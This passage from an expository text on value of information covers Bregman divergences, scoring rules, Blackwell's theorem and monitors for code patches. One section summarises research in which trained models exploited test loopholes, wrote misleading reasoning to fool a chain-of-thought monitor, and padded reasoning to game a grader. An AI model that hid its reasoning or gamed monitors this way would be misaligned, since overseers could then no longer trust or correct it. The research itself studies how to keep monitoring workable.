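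The square of the variance cannot be the minimum expected loss in any decision problem. With two states numbered 0 and 1, the variance when state 1 has probability q is q(1 − q), and its square is convex near q = 0 and q = 1, so a signal can raise it on average. Suppose a person's belief q is 0.05 and a signal will move it to 0 or 0.1 with equal probability. The squared variance starts at 0.0023 and averages 0.0041 after the signal. Minimum expected loss cannot rise on average like this, because a free signal never has negative value.

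### Why the two kinds of measure agree on average

Frankel and Kamenica's third theorem concerns a valid measure of information, d, and a valid measure of uncertainty, H. The average of d equals the average fall in H, for every prior and every signal, if and only if a single decision problem can produce both. In that case each determines the other, because d is the Bregman divergence of H, and H(q) is the average amount of information, measured by d, in learning the state exactly. For the reviewer, H(q) is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.14.

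A Bregman divergence, which takes its name from a 1967 paper by the mathematician Lev Bregman, measures how far a curve has bent away from its tangent. Draw the graph of H and lay a straight line against it that touches it at the prior, q. The divergence is the vertical gap, at the posterior p, between that line and the graph below it:

$$d(p,q) = H(q) + H'(q)\,(p-q) - H(p),$$

where H′(q) is the slope of the line. With more than two states, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions.

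In the reviewer's problem, H is the tent C, and the tangent at 0.2 is the left side of the tent, extended past the peak. At the quiet posterior, 0.053, the line and the tent coincide, so the gap is zero. At the alarm posterior, 0.667, the line is at 0.467 and the tent is at 0.10, so the gap is 0.367. These gaps are the two values of v.

In the same picture, the fall in C is the gap between the tent and a horizontal line that meets the tangent at the prior. Away from the prior, the tangent and the horizontal line differ by H′(q)(p − q). The tangent is 0.327 higher at the alarm posterior and 0.103 lower at the quiet one. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these differences cancel, since 0.24 × 0.327 and 0.76 × 0.103 are both about 0.078. This always happens, because the posteriors average to the prior. The two measures therefore have the same average, even though they can differ for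 every result.

Any other straight line through that point would also give the right average. But a line that isn't a tangent passes below the graph somewhere, and an observation that moved the belief there would have a negative measure, so only a tangent satisfies positivity. At the peak of the tent, where the graph has a corner, many lines touch the graph without crossing it, and each corresponds to a different way of breaking the tie between shipping and holding.

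Chodrow (2025), in *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences*, proves a related result that does not involve a decision-maker. Bregman divergences are the only comparison functions that make two common measures of variation in a weighted collection of vectors agree for every collection.

### Entropy with Kullback–Leibler divergence, variance with squared distance

The Bregman divergence of entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

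$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p_s \log_2 \frac{p_s}{q_s}.$$

In the decision behind this pair, a forecaster states a probability for each state and loses −log₂ of the probability they gave to the state that occurs. At belief p, the expected loss from stating a is −Σ p_s log₂ a_s, which is smallest when a = p and then equals the entropy of p. Keeping the old forecast q gives an expected loss of −Σ p_s log₂ q_s, which exceeds this minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) gives a short proof of the entropy result and another for variance.

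A more practical decision leads to the same pair. Suppose someone has to choose a code for recording the states and wants to keep the average record short, which means giving common states short codes. Apart from rounding, entropy is the average length of the best code, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra length from using a code designed for the wrong probabilities. A code designed for a 20% fault rate would add an average of about 0.74 bits for each patch that had set off monitor A.

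Entropy's graph is vertical at its two ends, so the forecaster loses an infinite amount if they give a state zero probability and it then occurs. Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. The reviewer, for example, can never lose more than 0.7 by shipping a patch, however sure they were.

Variance corresponds to squared distance. In the staged release, where the loss was quadratic, the value of an observation was the square of the change in the mean, and the expected loss from uncertainty was the variance.

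Here are the three pairs for monitor A, with entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits:

| | Alarm | Quiet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in C | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.088 |
| v(p,q) | 0.367 | 0 | 0.088 |
| Fall in entropy | −0.196 | 0.424 | 0.275 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.737 | 0.130 | 0.275 |
| Fall in variance | −0.062 | 0.110 | 0.069 |
| Squared distance | 0.218 | 0.022 | 0.069 |

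In each pair, the two measures have the same average, but the fall in uncertainty is larger for the quiet result and the divergence is larger for the alarm. The average fall in entropy does not match the average squared distance, even after a change of units, because it is 4.0 times as large for monitor A but 4.5 times as large for a test that reveals the state.

The contrast is sharpest for measurements with normally distributed errors, an example that DeGroot worked out. Suppose an engineer's belief about some quantity is normal with variance 1, and an instrument's error is also normal with variance 1. Every reading then lowers the variance of the engineer's belief by exactly 0.5. The squared change in the mean also averages 0.5, but it varies from reading to reading. It is zero when the reading matches what the engineer expected and grows as the reading gets farther away, and for about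 two-thirds of readings it is below average. DeGroot thought this variation worth studying because a reading far from what the engineer expected may be a sign that the model is wrong, which the fall in variance cannot reveal here because it is the same for every reading.

The fall in variance is known before anyone sees the data, which makes it useless as a warning but lets a seller quote it in advance. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) extends the pairing of information with uncertainty to continuous quantities and applies it to the sale of data. In its example, a buyer wants to predict the sum of two unknown numbers, and the variance of that sum is 2. The seller has two noisy measurements, one of the first number plus three times the second, and one of three times the first plus the second. Together they cut the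 variance to 2/17. Their average alone cuts it just as far, while their difference leaves it at 2 because it carries no information about the sum. A buyer with a different quantity to predict might want only the difference.

### Why a distance between beliefs does not qualify

The distance the belief moves, |p − q|, satisfies null-information and positivity as a measure of information, but not order-invariance. The reviewer ends up knowing the same thing whether the full test or monitor A comes first, but the total movement differs. If the reviewer runs the full test first, the belief moves by 0.32 on average, and monitor A then adds nothing. If monitor A goes first, it moves the belief by 0.224 on average and the test moves it by another 0.182, for a total of 0.406.

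No metric satisfies order-invariance. A metric is a distance that is symmetric, is positive between any two different points, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose a metric did satisfy order-invariance. Then a weak signal followed by a full test would have to give the same average total as the test alone. Since no detour can be shorter, every detour would have to be exactly as long as the direct route. So the distance from q to certainty would equal the distance from q to p plus the distance from p to certainty. The same would hold with p and q exchanged. Adding the two equations shows that twice the distance between p and q is zero, which is impossible if they differ. The argument doesn't apply to squared distance, which isn't a metric because a detour can make the total smaller.

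Frankel and Kamenica show that this matters when a buyer pays for information by the piece. A seller paid in proportion to |p − q| would earn 0.32 by delivering the full test at once, but 0.406 by releasing monitor A's result first and the test afterwards, so the buyer would pay more for a delay. Among payment rules that never go below zero and pay nothing for an unchanged belief, only the valid measures of information never reward delay. They don't reward early disclosure either, because the seller's expected total is the same whatever the timing. Any rule that made it strictly better to disclose some information early would make it strictly better to hold back some other information.

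### The same idea in machine learning

Researchers who study the uncertainty of a model's predictions have been returning to expected loss. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) takes the loss a learner expects from its best possible prediction and divides it into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain even if the learner knew the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is the rest, the amount by which knowing them would reduce the expected loss. It is therefore a cost of uncertainty in the sense of C, with the true probabilities as the unknown state.

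Epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of loss. Suppose a classifier considers it equally likely that the chance of a fault in a patch is 10% or 40%. If all that counts is naming the more likely label, the label is "sound" either way, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Under log loss, which gives entropy, it is positive. The reviewer, who would ship at 10% and hold at 40%, could gain 0.05 on average by learning which chance was right, but someone who relied on the zero figure would see no reason to find out.

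Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers needn't choose among such measures by taste, because specifying the decision and its loss determines the measure. They also stress that the result is subjective, since it is the loss a person expects given their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. A reviewer who wrongly put the chance of a fault at 1% would calculate an expected loss from uncertainty of only 0.007 and see little point in checking.

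### What a result was worth, and what is left to gain

The measure v(p,q) gives the value of a result that has already arrived. C(p) gives the most that the person could still gain by learning more, which matters when deciding whether to keep looking. A large fall in C means that less remains to be gained, even if the observation hasn't improved the decision.

In 1962 DeGroot studied a stopping rule based on this, in which experiments continue until uncertainty falls to a level set in advance. Suppose running the full test adds a loss of 0.05 per patch. After an alarm from monitor A, C is 0.10, so the reviewer should run the test. After a quiet result, C is 0.037, so the reviewer should ship the patch without it. If the test were imperfect, C would be only an upper limit on the gain from running it, and the reviewer might do better to stop sooner.

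Once the test is available, the values of the monitor's results change too. At the prior, C is 0.14, so without the monitor the reviewer would test every patch. An alarm doesn't change that plan, so it is now worth nothing. After a quiet result, the reviewer skips the test, which would add 0.05 to the loss and remove only 0.037, so the quiet result is worth 0.013.

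## Entropy, Brier score and mutual information as averages over many decisions

The cost of uncertainty C is specific to the reviewer's decision, which has a threshold of 0.3. Entropy and variance come from decisions that the reviewer doesn't face, such as a forecaster's choice of what probability to state. When there are only two states, though, entropy and variance are both weighted sums of C over ship-or-hold decisions with every possible threshold.

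### Adding up the thresholds

Picture a crowd of reviewers who share the belief q but have different thresholds. Each one's stakes add up to 1, so a reviewer with threshold r gains 1 − r by holding a faulty patch and loses r by holding a sound one. That reviewer's cost of uncertainty is

$$C_r(q) = \begin{cases} q\,(1-r) & \text{if } q \le r,\\ (1-q)\,r & \text{if } q > r.\end{cases}$$

Now give each threshold a weight w(r) and add up the costs. Reviewers with thresholds below q hold the patch and the others ship it, so the total is

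$$H(q) = (1-q)\int_0^q r\,w(r)\,dr \;+\; q\int_q^1 (1-r)\,w(r)\,dr.$$

If every threshold has a weight of 2, this comes to (1 − q)q² + q(1 − q)², which simplifies to q(1 − q), the variance. If the weight is 1/(r(1 − r)), the terms inside the integrals reduce to 1/(1 − r) and 1/r, and the total is

$$-(1-q)\ln(1-q) - q\ln q.$$

This is entropy with natural logarithms. Dividing it by ln 2 gives bits.

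Frankel and Kamenica show that with two states every valid measure of uncertainty or information is a weighted sum of this kind. The graph of C_r is a tent with its peak at r, where the slope drops by 1, from 1 − r to −r. As q passes r, the slope of the weighted sum falls at the rate w(r), so w(r) = −H″(r). The weight is therefore largest at the thresholds where the graph of H bends most sharply. Applying the same weights to the threshold formula for v(p,q) gives the matching measure of information. For example, with a constant weight of 2, the thresholds between q and p contribute a total of (p − q)².

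### Scoring rules

Statisticians often judge forecasters by a scoring rule, a formula that gives a penalty for each combination of stated probability and outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is a logarithmic penalty, and its lowest expected value is the entropy of the forecaster's beliefs.

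Both rules can be built from the crowd of reviewers. Suppose a forecaster states a probability a that a patch is faulty, and every reviewer acts on it. Those with thresholds below a hold the patch, and those with thresholds above a ship it. If the patch is faulty, each reviewer who shipped it misses a gain of 1 − r. If it is sound, each reviewer who held it loses r. The total losses are

$$\int_a^1 (1-r)\,w(r)\,dr \;\text{ if faulty,}\qquad \int_0^a r\,w(r)\,dr \;\text{ if sound.}$$

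With a weight of 2, these are (1 − a)² and a², the Brier score. With the entropy weights, they are −ln a and −ln(1 − a), the log score. Both rules are proper because a forecaster who states their actual belief directs every reviewer to the action the forecaster thinks best.

The source for this in statistics is Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Its method of comparing forecasters includes, as special cases, every proper scoring rule and every comparison based on a single two-action decision.

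The two scores differ mainly in how much weight they give extreme thresholds. The log score gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 0.5 but about 101 to a threshold of 0.01. Its weights rise so steeply near 0 and 1 that their total is infinite. They therefore can't be turned into probabilities for picking a user at random, so entropy is strictly a weighted sum rather than an average. Frankel and Kamenica place both measures in a family with weights r^γ(1 − r)^γ, where variance has γ = 0 and entropy has γ = −1. The total weight is finite only when γ is greater than −1.

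A better log score may therefore come from thresholds that a given user never faces. Suppose an upgrade to monitor A splits its quiet results into two equal groups. In a thousand patches, 380 are now certain to be sound. The other 380 include all 40 of the faulty patches that the monitor misses, so each has a 10.5% probability of a fault. The upgrade increases the monitor's expected improvement in the log score by 15%, from 0.275 to 0.317 bits, but increases its expected improvement in the Brier score by only 3%. The reviewer, whose threshold is 0.3, still ships both groups and gains nothing. The upgrade helps only people with thresholds below 0.105, who would hold a patch at a 10.5% risk but can now safely ship the other group.

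Proper scoring rules are used to estimate probabilities from data as well as to evaluate forecasts, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews both uses. Someone who fits a model by minimising log loss gives heavy weight to users whose probability thresholds for acting are close to 0 or 1, perhaps without meaning to.

### Monitor B

Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces entropy. It is popular because you can calculate it from only the prior and the signal's error rates, so an engineer can compare two monitors without knowing how anyone will use them. But the monitor with higher mutual information can be less useful to a particular user.

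Monitor B is more cautious than monitor A. It alarms on only 50% of faulty patches, but on just 1% of sound ones. With the prior still at 0.2, the two compare as follows:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on faulty patches | 80% | 50% |
| Alarms on sound patches | 10% | 1% |
| Probability of a fault after an alarm | 0.667 | 0.926 |
| Probability of a fault after a quiet result | 0.053 | 0.112 |
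| Mutual information (bits) | 0.275 | 0.229 |
| Average fall in variance | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| Value at r = 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| Value at r = 0.8 | 0 | 0.0136 |

Monitor A has more mutual information and is worth more to the original reviewer. Delay is much more serious for a patch that would end an outage. Holding a sound patch then loses 0.8 and holding a faulty one gains only 0.2, so holding is better only when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.8. An alarm from monitor A raises that probability to 0.667. The reviewer still ships the patch, so monitor A is worth nothing here. An alarm from monitor B raises the probability to 0.926, and the reviewer gains an expected 0.126 by holding the patch. Since monitor B raises an alarm on 10.8% of patches, it is worth 0.0136 per patch.

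The weights show where monitor A gets its lead of 0.046 bits. Each monitor's value is a tent-shaped function of the threshold, peaking at the prior and reaching zero at the two posteriors. The two curves cross at r = 5/11, or about 0.45. Monitor A is worth more below that point and monitor B above it, so neither is better for every decision. Monitor A leads by 0.063 bits over thresholds below 0.2 and by 0.031 bits between 0.2 and 0.45, while monitor B leads by 0.048 bits over the higher thresholds. Without the thresholds below 0.2, monitor B would be ahead. Monitor A's lead in mutual information therefore depends on people who would hold these patches by default, which neither reviewer above would do.

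Accuracy is the share of patches that a person labels correctly by naming the more probable state. It treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, so it corresponds to a single threshold of 0.5. Calling every patch sound gives an accuracy of 80%, compared with 88% using monitor A and 89.2% using monitor B. So even a user who only wants to be right as often as possible should choose monitor B, although it has less mutual information.

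### Do people look for information or for better decisions?

Psychologists have tested which of these measures people follow when they choose what to find out. *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) compared several, including information gain, the average fall in entropy, and probability gain, the improvement in the chance of a correct guess. Earlier experiments couldn't tell these measures apart because the same question usually scored highest on all of them. The team therefore used a computer to search for cases in which the measures conflicted strongly.

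The subjects, 129 students, classified pictures of plankton as one of two species. In the first phase they saw two features of each specimen, guessed its species and learned whether they were right. They continued until their guesses were almost always the best available, which took the median student between 690 and 1,082 trials, depending on the condition. The 113 who succeeded then did 101 trials in which they could look at only one feature before guessing.

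In one condition, 70% of specimens belonged to species a. The first feature had a form that appeared in 24% of species b and never in species a. Looking at this feature raised the chance of a correct guess by 7.2 percentage points but provided only 0.135 bits of information. The second feature had a form that appeared in 57% of species a and never in species b. It provided 0.280 bits but couldn't improve any guess, because the best guess was species a whether or not the form was present. When the form was present, the specimen was certainly species a, and when it was absent, species a was still slightly more likely, at 50.1%.

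In this condition, 82% of students preferred the feature that improved their guesses, and the median student looked at it on 97% of trials. Across all four conditions, between 82% and 97% preferred the feature with the higher probability gain. In a follow-up, two features had equal probability gain, but one had higher information gain and was the only one that could give certainty. Only 12 of 22 students preferred it. Most of them didn't seem to use information that couldn't improve a guess, even to break a tie.

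When students instead read the same probabilities as percentages in a story about aliens, only 27% in the condition just described chose the feature that improved guesses. The most common choice in all four conditions was the feature with more information gain, although in two of them the split was indistinguishable from chance. A student's choice in one version of the task didn't predict their choice in the other.

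Every correct guess in this experiment was worth the same, so improving accuracy and improving the payoff were the same thing. Meder and Nelson (2012) separated the two in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*. Their 91 volunteers in Berlin first learned the plankton task with right-or-wrong feedback. Some then searched under unequal payoffs, in which a correct guess of one species paid €2 and a correct guess of the other paid €1 or €0.20. When the payoffs were €2 and €1, one feature raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and expected earnings by about half a cent per trial, while the other raised accuracy by only 0.3 points but expected earnings by 12 cents.

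Of the people with unequal payoffs, 74% still preferred the feature that improved accuracy, compared with 69% of those with equal payoffs. Telling people about the payoffs made no detectable difference to what they looked at.

A second experiment used unequal payoffs during learning too. None of the 20 people who searched under those payoffs preferred the accuracy feature. Of another 23 who switched to equal payoffs, only two chose it, although it was now better for both accuracy and money. These groups are small, and only 43 of the 80 recruits had mastered the harder learning task, but the difference from the first experiment is very large. People seem to learn which feature is useful for the decision they practised and to keep using it after the payoffs change. An engineer used to choosing monitors by accuracy could easily do the same.

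### Sensitivity in medical decisions

Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, examined the measures then used to judge which uncertain numbers matter in models of medical decisions. Some measures were based on how close a number was to the point at which the recommended treatment would change, some on the probability of a change, and some on entropy. They argued that all of these focus on whether the decision might change and leave out how much the patient would gain, which is often little. They proposed using the value of learning the number exactly, which equals the probability that the knowledge would change the treatment multiplied by the average gain when it does. They compared the measures on three published problems and concluded that the usual ones can greatly overstate how sensitive a decision is.

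*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) gives a worked example. An earlier study had compared treatments for a throat cancer and found surgery followed by radiation to be best, with an expected 108 weeks of quality-adjusted survival. The choice had appeared sensitive to five inputs, including the death rate from surgery, because varying them changed which treatment was best. Felli and Hazen found that learning any one of the five exactly would be worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the earlier study had not flagged. Learning all of the inputs together would be worth about six weeks.

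Those values depend on the probability distributions that Felli and Hazen chose to fit the ranges in the original study, and on their assumption that the inputs were independent. It is up to the patient and doctor to decide whether nine days is a small gain, but they can discuss nine days more easily than a distance from a threshold or a number of bits. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* recommends the same approach and observes that practitioners in those fields have paid it little attention.

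### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) ask how much such a monitor can gain from the reasoning. The monitor predicts some property Y of the model's output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. They define uplift, δ, as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt.

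They prove that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)},$$

where I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between the property Y and the reasoning Z, given the prompt X, in natural units. If the mutual information is zero, there can be no uplift. The limit is loose for signals like the ones in the patch example. For monitor A it is 0.62, while the actual gain in accuracy is 0.08. For monitor B the limit is lower, at 0.56, but the gain is higher, at 0.092.

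Positive mutual information between the reasoning and the output doesn't guarantee any uplift. One reason is that the reasoning may be informative about the output but not about Y, the property that matters. For example, it might reveal which algorithm the code will use but not whether the code cheats. The paper splits the information that the reasoning carries about the output into a part about Y and a remainder, and only the part about Y can help the monitor.

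The threshold is the other reason. The noisier monitor described earlier, with false alarms on 30% of sound patches, provides 0.12 bits of information about the fault itself, but its alarms raise the probability of a fault only to 0.4. The best guess is still "sound", so the uplift in accuracy is zero. The monitor is still worth 0.04 to the reviewer with a threshold of 0.3. Uplift measures the gain only at a threshold of 0.5, so a monitor with zero uplift can still be useful at other thresholds.

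Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues bound the shortfall in terms of two errors. The information gap arises when a monitor misreads what the reasoning implies about the output, as it might if the model reasoned in a private code. Elicitation error arises when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it could see the output, perhaps because the definition of cheating is vague. A monitor that is a copy of the model has no information gap, but it can still make elicitation errors.

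Their main experiments trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, on three tasks with a loophole:

- In a programming task, code could earn the full reward by passing two visible tests without solving the general problem.
- In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct.
- In a task of translating theorems into Lean, a trivial statement that compiled was enough.

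A second model of similar size read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the answer exploited the loophole.

In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor became much less accurate even when training rewarded only the answers. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding a reward for passing the monitor reduced its accuracy further on all three tasks. Then adding a reward for mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which needs no labels showing which answers cheated, largely preserved the monitor's accuracy. Models also exploited the loophole less, although they still did so fairly often on the Lean task. Another model's rating of how fully the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.7 to 2.6 for programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 for Lean.

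Mutual information was not a reliable substitute for accuracy. While the programming and mathematics models were learning to fool the monitor, the two measures fell together, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. For Lean the correlation was −0.10. Once training rewarded mutual information directly, the correlations were 0.35 for programming, 0.04 for mathematics and −0.42 for Lean. Low correlations can be expected when both measures stay high, because neither varies much, but this doesn't explain the Lean result, where the two were weakly related under every reward. The experiments are good evidence for using mutual information as a training reward when there are no labels, but one still has to measure a monitor's errors to find out how well it works.

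Models might also learn to inflate the measure by copying the answer into their reasoning. The researchers tested this with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its reasoning texts contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, this share rose to 55.1% and the estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and the researchers conclude that gaming is possible but uncommon. The rise in copying warrants more caution than the 1% figure alone would.

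### When nobody knows the payoffs

People often can't use the payoffs of the actual decision, even though these conflicts seem to favor always doing so. In *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018) consider an analyst whose forecast will be used in many decisions, some of which nobody has thought of yet. Because the analyst has no list of actions and no payoffs, Borgonovo and colleagues suggest treating the forecast itself as the action and a scoring rule as the payoff.

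The analyst must still choose a scoring rule that suits the kind of forecast being made. In one example, an analyst forecasts the time until a critical event, which depends on two uncertain rates. Measured by variance, the second rate matters 19% more than the first. But variance corresponds to squared error, which rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean, and this analyst is reporting a whole distribution. A suitable rule is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will it happen by time t?" Under that rule, the second rate matters 11% less than the first.

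A generic measure is also useful when a monitor has many users. Suppose a company sells monitors to reviewers whose thresholds are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and each reviewer's stakes add up to 1. The average value of a monitor to these customers is half the average fall in variance, which is 0.034 per patch for monitor A and 0.032 for monitor B. If the company can offer only one, monitor A gives the higher total value. Even so, 47% of customers would do better with monitor B and 40% with monitor A. The other 13% have thresholds so extreme that neither monitor would change what they do.

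A company that knows roughly who its customers are can do better by choosing its own weights. If their thresholds all lie between 0.2 and 0.4, they should all prefer monitor A, and if the thresholds all lie between 0.5 and 0.9, they should all prefer monitor B, whatever the mutual information. If the company knows nothing about its customers, it can publish both error rates for each monitor and let them do the calculation with their own priors and payoffs.

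## Blackwell's theorem: when one signal is better for every decision

A company choosing between monitors A and B can't satisfy all its customers, because those with low thresholds do better with A and those with high thresholds do better with B. For some other pairs of monitors, every customer would make the same choice, whatever their prior and payoffs. One signal ranks above another in the Blackwell order if it is at least as valuable in every decision problem. The order is named after the statistician David Blackwell, who showed in the early 1950s how to recognise when one signal ranks above another.

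### Adding noise to monitor A

Suppose monitor A's reports reach the reviewer over a bad connection, which reverses one report in ten at random. Call the reports that arrive monitor C. Monitor C alarms when A alarms and the connection works, or when A doesn't alarm and the connection reverses the report. The probability of an alarm is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for a faulty patch and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for a sound one.

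An alarm from monitor C raises the probability of a fault to 0.507, and a quiet result lowers it to 0.073, so the reviewer still holds after an alarm and ships after a quiet result. In a thousand patches, the reviewer holds 148 faulty ones and 144 sound ones. The net gain is 0.7 × 148 − 0.3 × 144 = 60.4, so monitor C is worth 0.060 per patch, compared with 0.088 for monitor A. About two-thirds of this difference comes from the 76 quiet results that turn into alarms, because 72 of those patches are sound.

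Monitor C is a garbling of monitor A, meaning a signal produced by adding random noise to another signal without looking at the state again. Write σ(x|s) for the probability that the original signal delivers observation x in state s, and σ′(y|s) for the same thing in the noisy version. Then

$$\sigma'(y\mid s) = \sum_x \sigma(x\mid s)\,M(y\mid x),$$

where M(y|x) is the probability that the noise turns x into y. M has to be the same in every state, because noise that depended on the state would carry information of its own. For monitors A and C, with faulty patches in the top row and alarms in the left column, the formula is a product of matrices:

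$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.74&0.26\\0.18&0.82\end{pmatrix}.$$

No reviewer, whatever their payoffs, can do better with monitor C than with monitor A, because anyone who has monitor A can imitate monitor C. After each report, they roll a ten-sided die and reverse the report if the die shows a 1. They can then follow any plan written for monitor C. In each state, they take each action with the same probability as they would with monitor C itself, so the plan has the same expected payoff in each state and therefore under any prior. The best plan for monitor A is at least as good as this imitation. The same argument works for any signal and any garbling of it.

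A signal that is higher in the Blackwell order is never worse, but it may be no better for a particular decision. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) compares one reading of an instrument that is right three times out of four with two independent readings of it. One reading is a garbling of two, since a person can look at both and ignore the second. But if the person only has to guess which of two equally likely states is true, the second reading doesn't help. If the readings agree, they support the guess the person would have made from the first alone. If they disagree, the odds are even, so that guess is still as good as the other.

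### The theorem

For two signals σ and σ′ with finitely many states and observations, Blackwell's theorem is that these conditions are equivalent:

- σ is at least as valuable as σ′ in every decision problem and for every prior.
- σ′ is a garbling of σ.
- For every prior, the posteriors from σ are a mean-preserving spread of the posteriors from σ′.

The imitation argument shows that the garbling condition implies the condition on value. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, also proved the converse for two states, but did not know whether it held in general. The statisticians Sherman and Stein soon proved it for signals with finitely many observations. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many observations.

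We need to check the condition on value at only one prior, as long as that prior gives every state a nonzero probability. Changing the prior affects the choice of action in the same way as rescaling the payoffs in each state. For example, a reviewer with a prior of 0.4 that the patch is faulty makes the same choices as one with a prior of 0.2 whose payoffs are twice as large when the patch is faulty and three-quarters as large when it is sound. A comparison that covers every set of payoffs at one prior therefore covers every prior.

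### Posteriors that spread out

One distribution of posteriors is a mean-preserving spread of another if you can produce it by splitting each of the other's posteriors into several whose average is the original. For example, monitor A's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of monitor C's. Of monitor C's 292 alarms in a thousand patches, 216 were alarms from monitor A, where the probability of a fault is 0.667, and 76 were quiet results from monitor A, where it is 0.053. The average over these 292 patches is 0.507, which is monitor C's posterior after an alarm. Its posterior after a quiet result, 0.073, is likewise the average over 684 quiet results and 24 alarms from monitor A.

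This happens with every garbling. Monitor C's report adds no information about the patch for someone who already knows monitor A's report, so the posterior after monitor C's report is an average of the posteriors that monitor A could have given. A garbling can therefore never produce a posterior more extreme than the most extreme one from the original signal.

A spread never lowers the expected payoff in any decision, because splitting one belief into several with the same average has the same effect as a free observation. The garbling condition implies the spread condition, which implies the condition on value. To prove that the three conditions are equivalent, one must still show that a signal that is more valuable in every decision can always be garbled to produce the other.

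### The converse: finding a decision that favours the other signal

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, describe this direction as much harder than the other. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives a short argument based on a 2019 proof by de Oliveira. Suppose σ′ is not a garbling of σ. We want to construct a decision in which σ′ does better than σ.

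Suppose the person's action is to name one of the observations that σ′ can produce. Someone who sees σ′ can name what they see, so their actions have the same probabilities as σ′ in every state. Someone who sees only σ can't match those probabilities with any rule, because such a rule would be a garbling that turns σ into σ′.

Now describe each rule by a list of numbers d(a|s), the probability of each action in each state, and treat the list as a point in space. The points that a person can reach with σ form a closed, bounded set. The set is also convex, because choosing between two rules at random gives any point on the line between them. The point for σ′ lies outside this set. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface then divides the point from the set, and the coefficients of that surface are numbers v(a,s) such that

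$$\sum_{a,s} v(a,s)\,d(a\mid s) \;<\; \sum_{a,s} v(a,s)\,\sigma'(a\mid s)$$

for every rule d that a person could follow using σ. If v is the payoff table and all states are equally likely, the right side is proportional to the expected payoff from using σ′ and the left side to the expected payoff from any use of σ. So σ′ is strictly better in this decision, and σ can't be the more valuable signal in every decision problem.

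### Monitors A and B on an error-rate curve

With two states and two actions, the space in this proof is small enough to draw. The horizontal axis shows the share of sound patches that the reviewer holds, and the vertical axis shows the share of faulty patches held. Following monitor A's alarms gives the point (0.1, 0.8), and following monitor B's gives (0.01, 0.5). A reviewer can also ignore the monitor and ship everything, at (0, 0), or hold everything, at (1, 1). Choosing at random between two of these plans gives a point on the straight line joining them. The upper edge of the region that a reviewer can reach with a monitor is that monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

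For two states, one signal is a garbling of another exactly when its ROC curve never rises above the other's. Monitor C's point, (0.18, 0.74), lies below monitor A's curve, which is at 0.818 there, as expected since C is a garbling of A. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01, monitor B catches 50% of faulty patches and monitor A's curve is at only 8%. At a rate of 0.1, monitor A catches 80% and monitor B's curve is at 54.5%. The curves of A and B therefore cross, so neither monitor is a garbling of the other.

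Trying to construct the garbling leads to the same conclusion. Suppose noise turns monitor A's alarms into alarms with probability a, and its quiet results into alarms with probability b. To reproduce monitor B, it would have to satisfy

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0.5, \qquad 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.01.$$

The only solution is a = 0.64 and b = −0.06, but b is a probability and can't be negative. Going from monitor B to monitor A would require a = 1.51, which is more than 1.

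The curves also show which people should prefer each monitor. For someone with prior q and threshold r, whose stakes add up to 1, a plan that holds a share t of faulty patches and a share f of sound ones has an expected payoff of

$$q(1-r)\,t-(1-q)\,r\,f.$$

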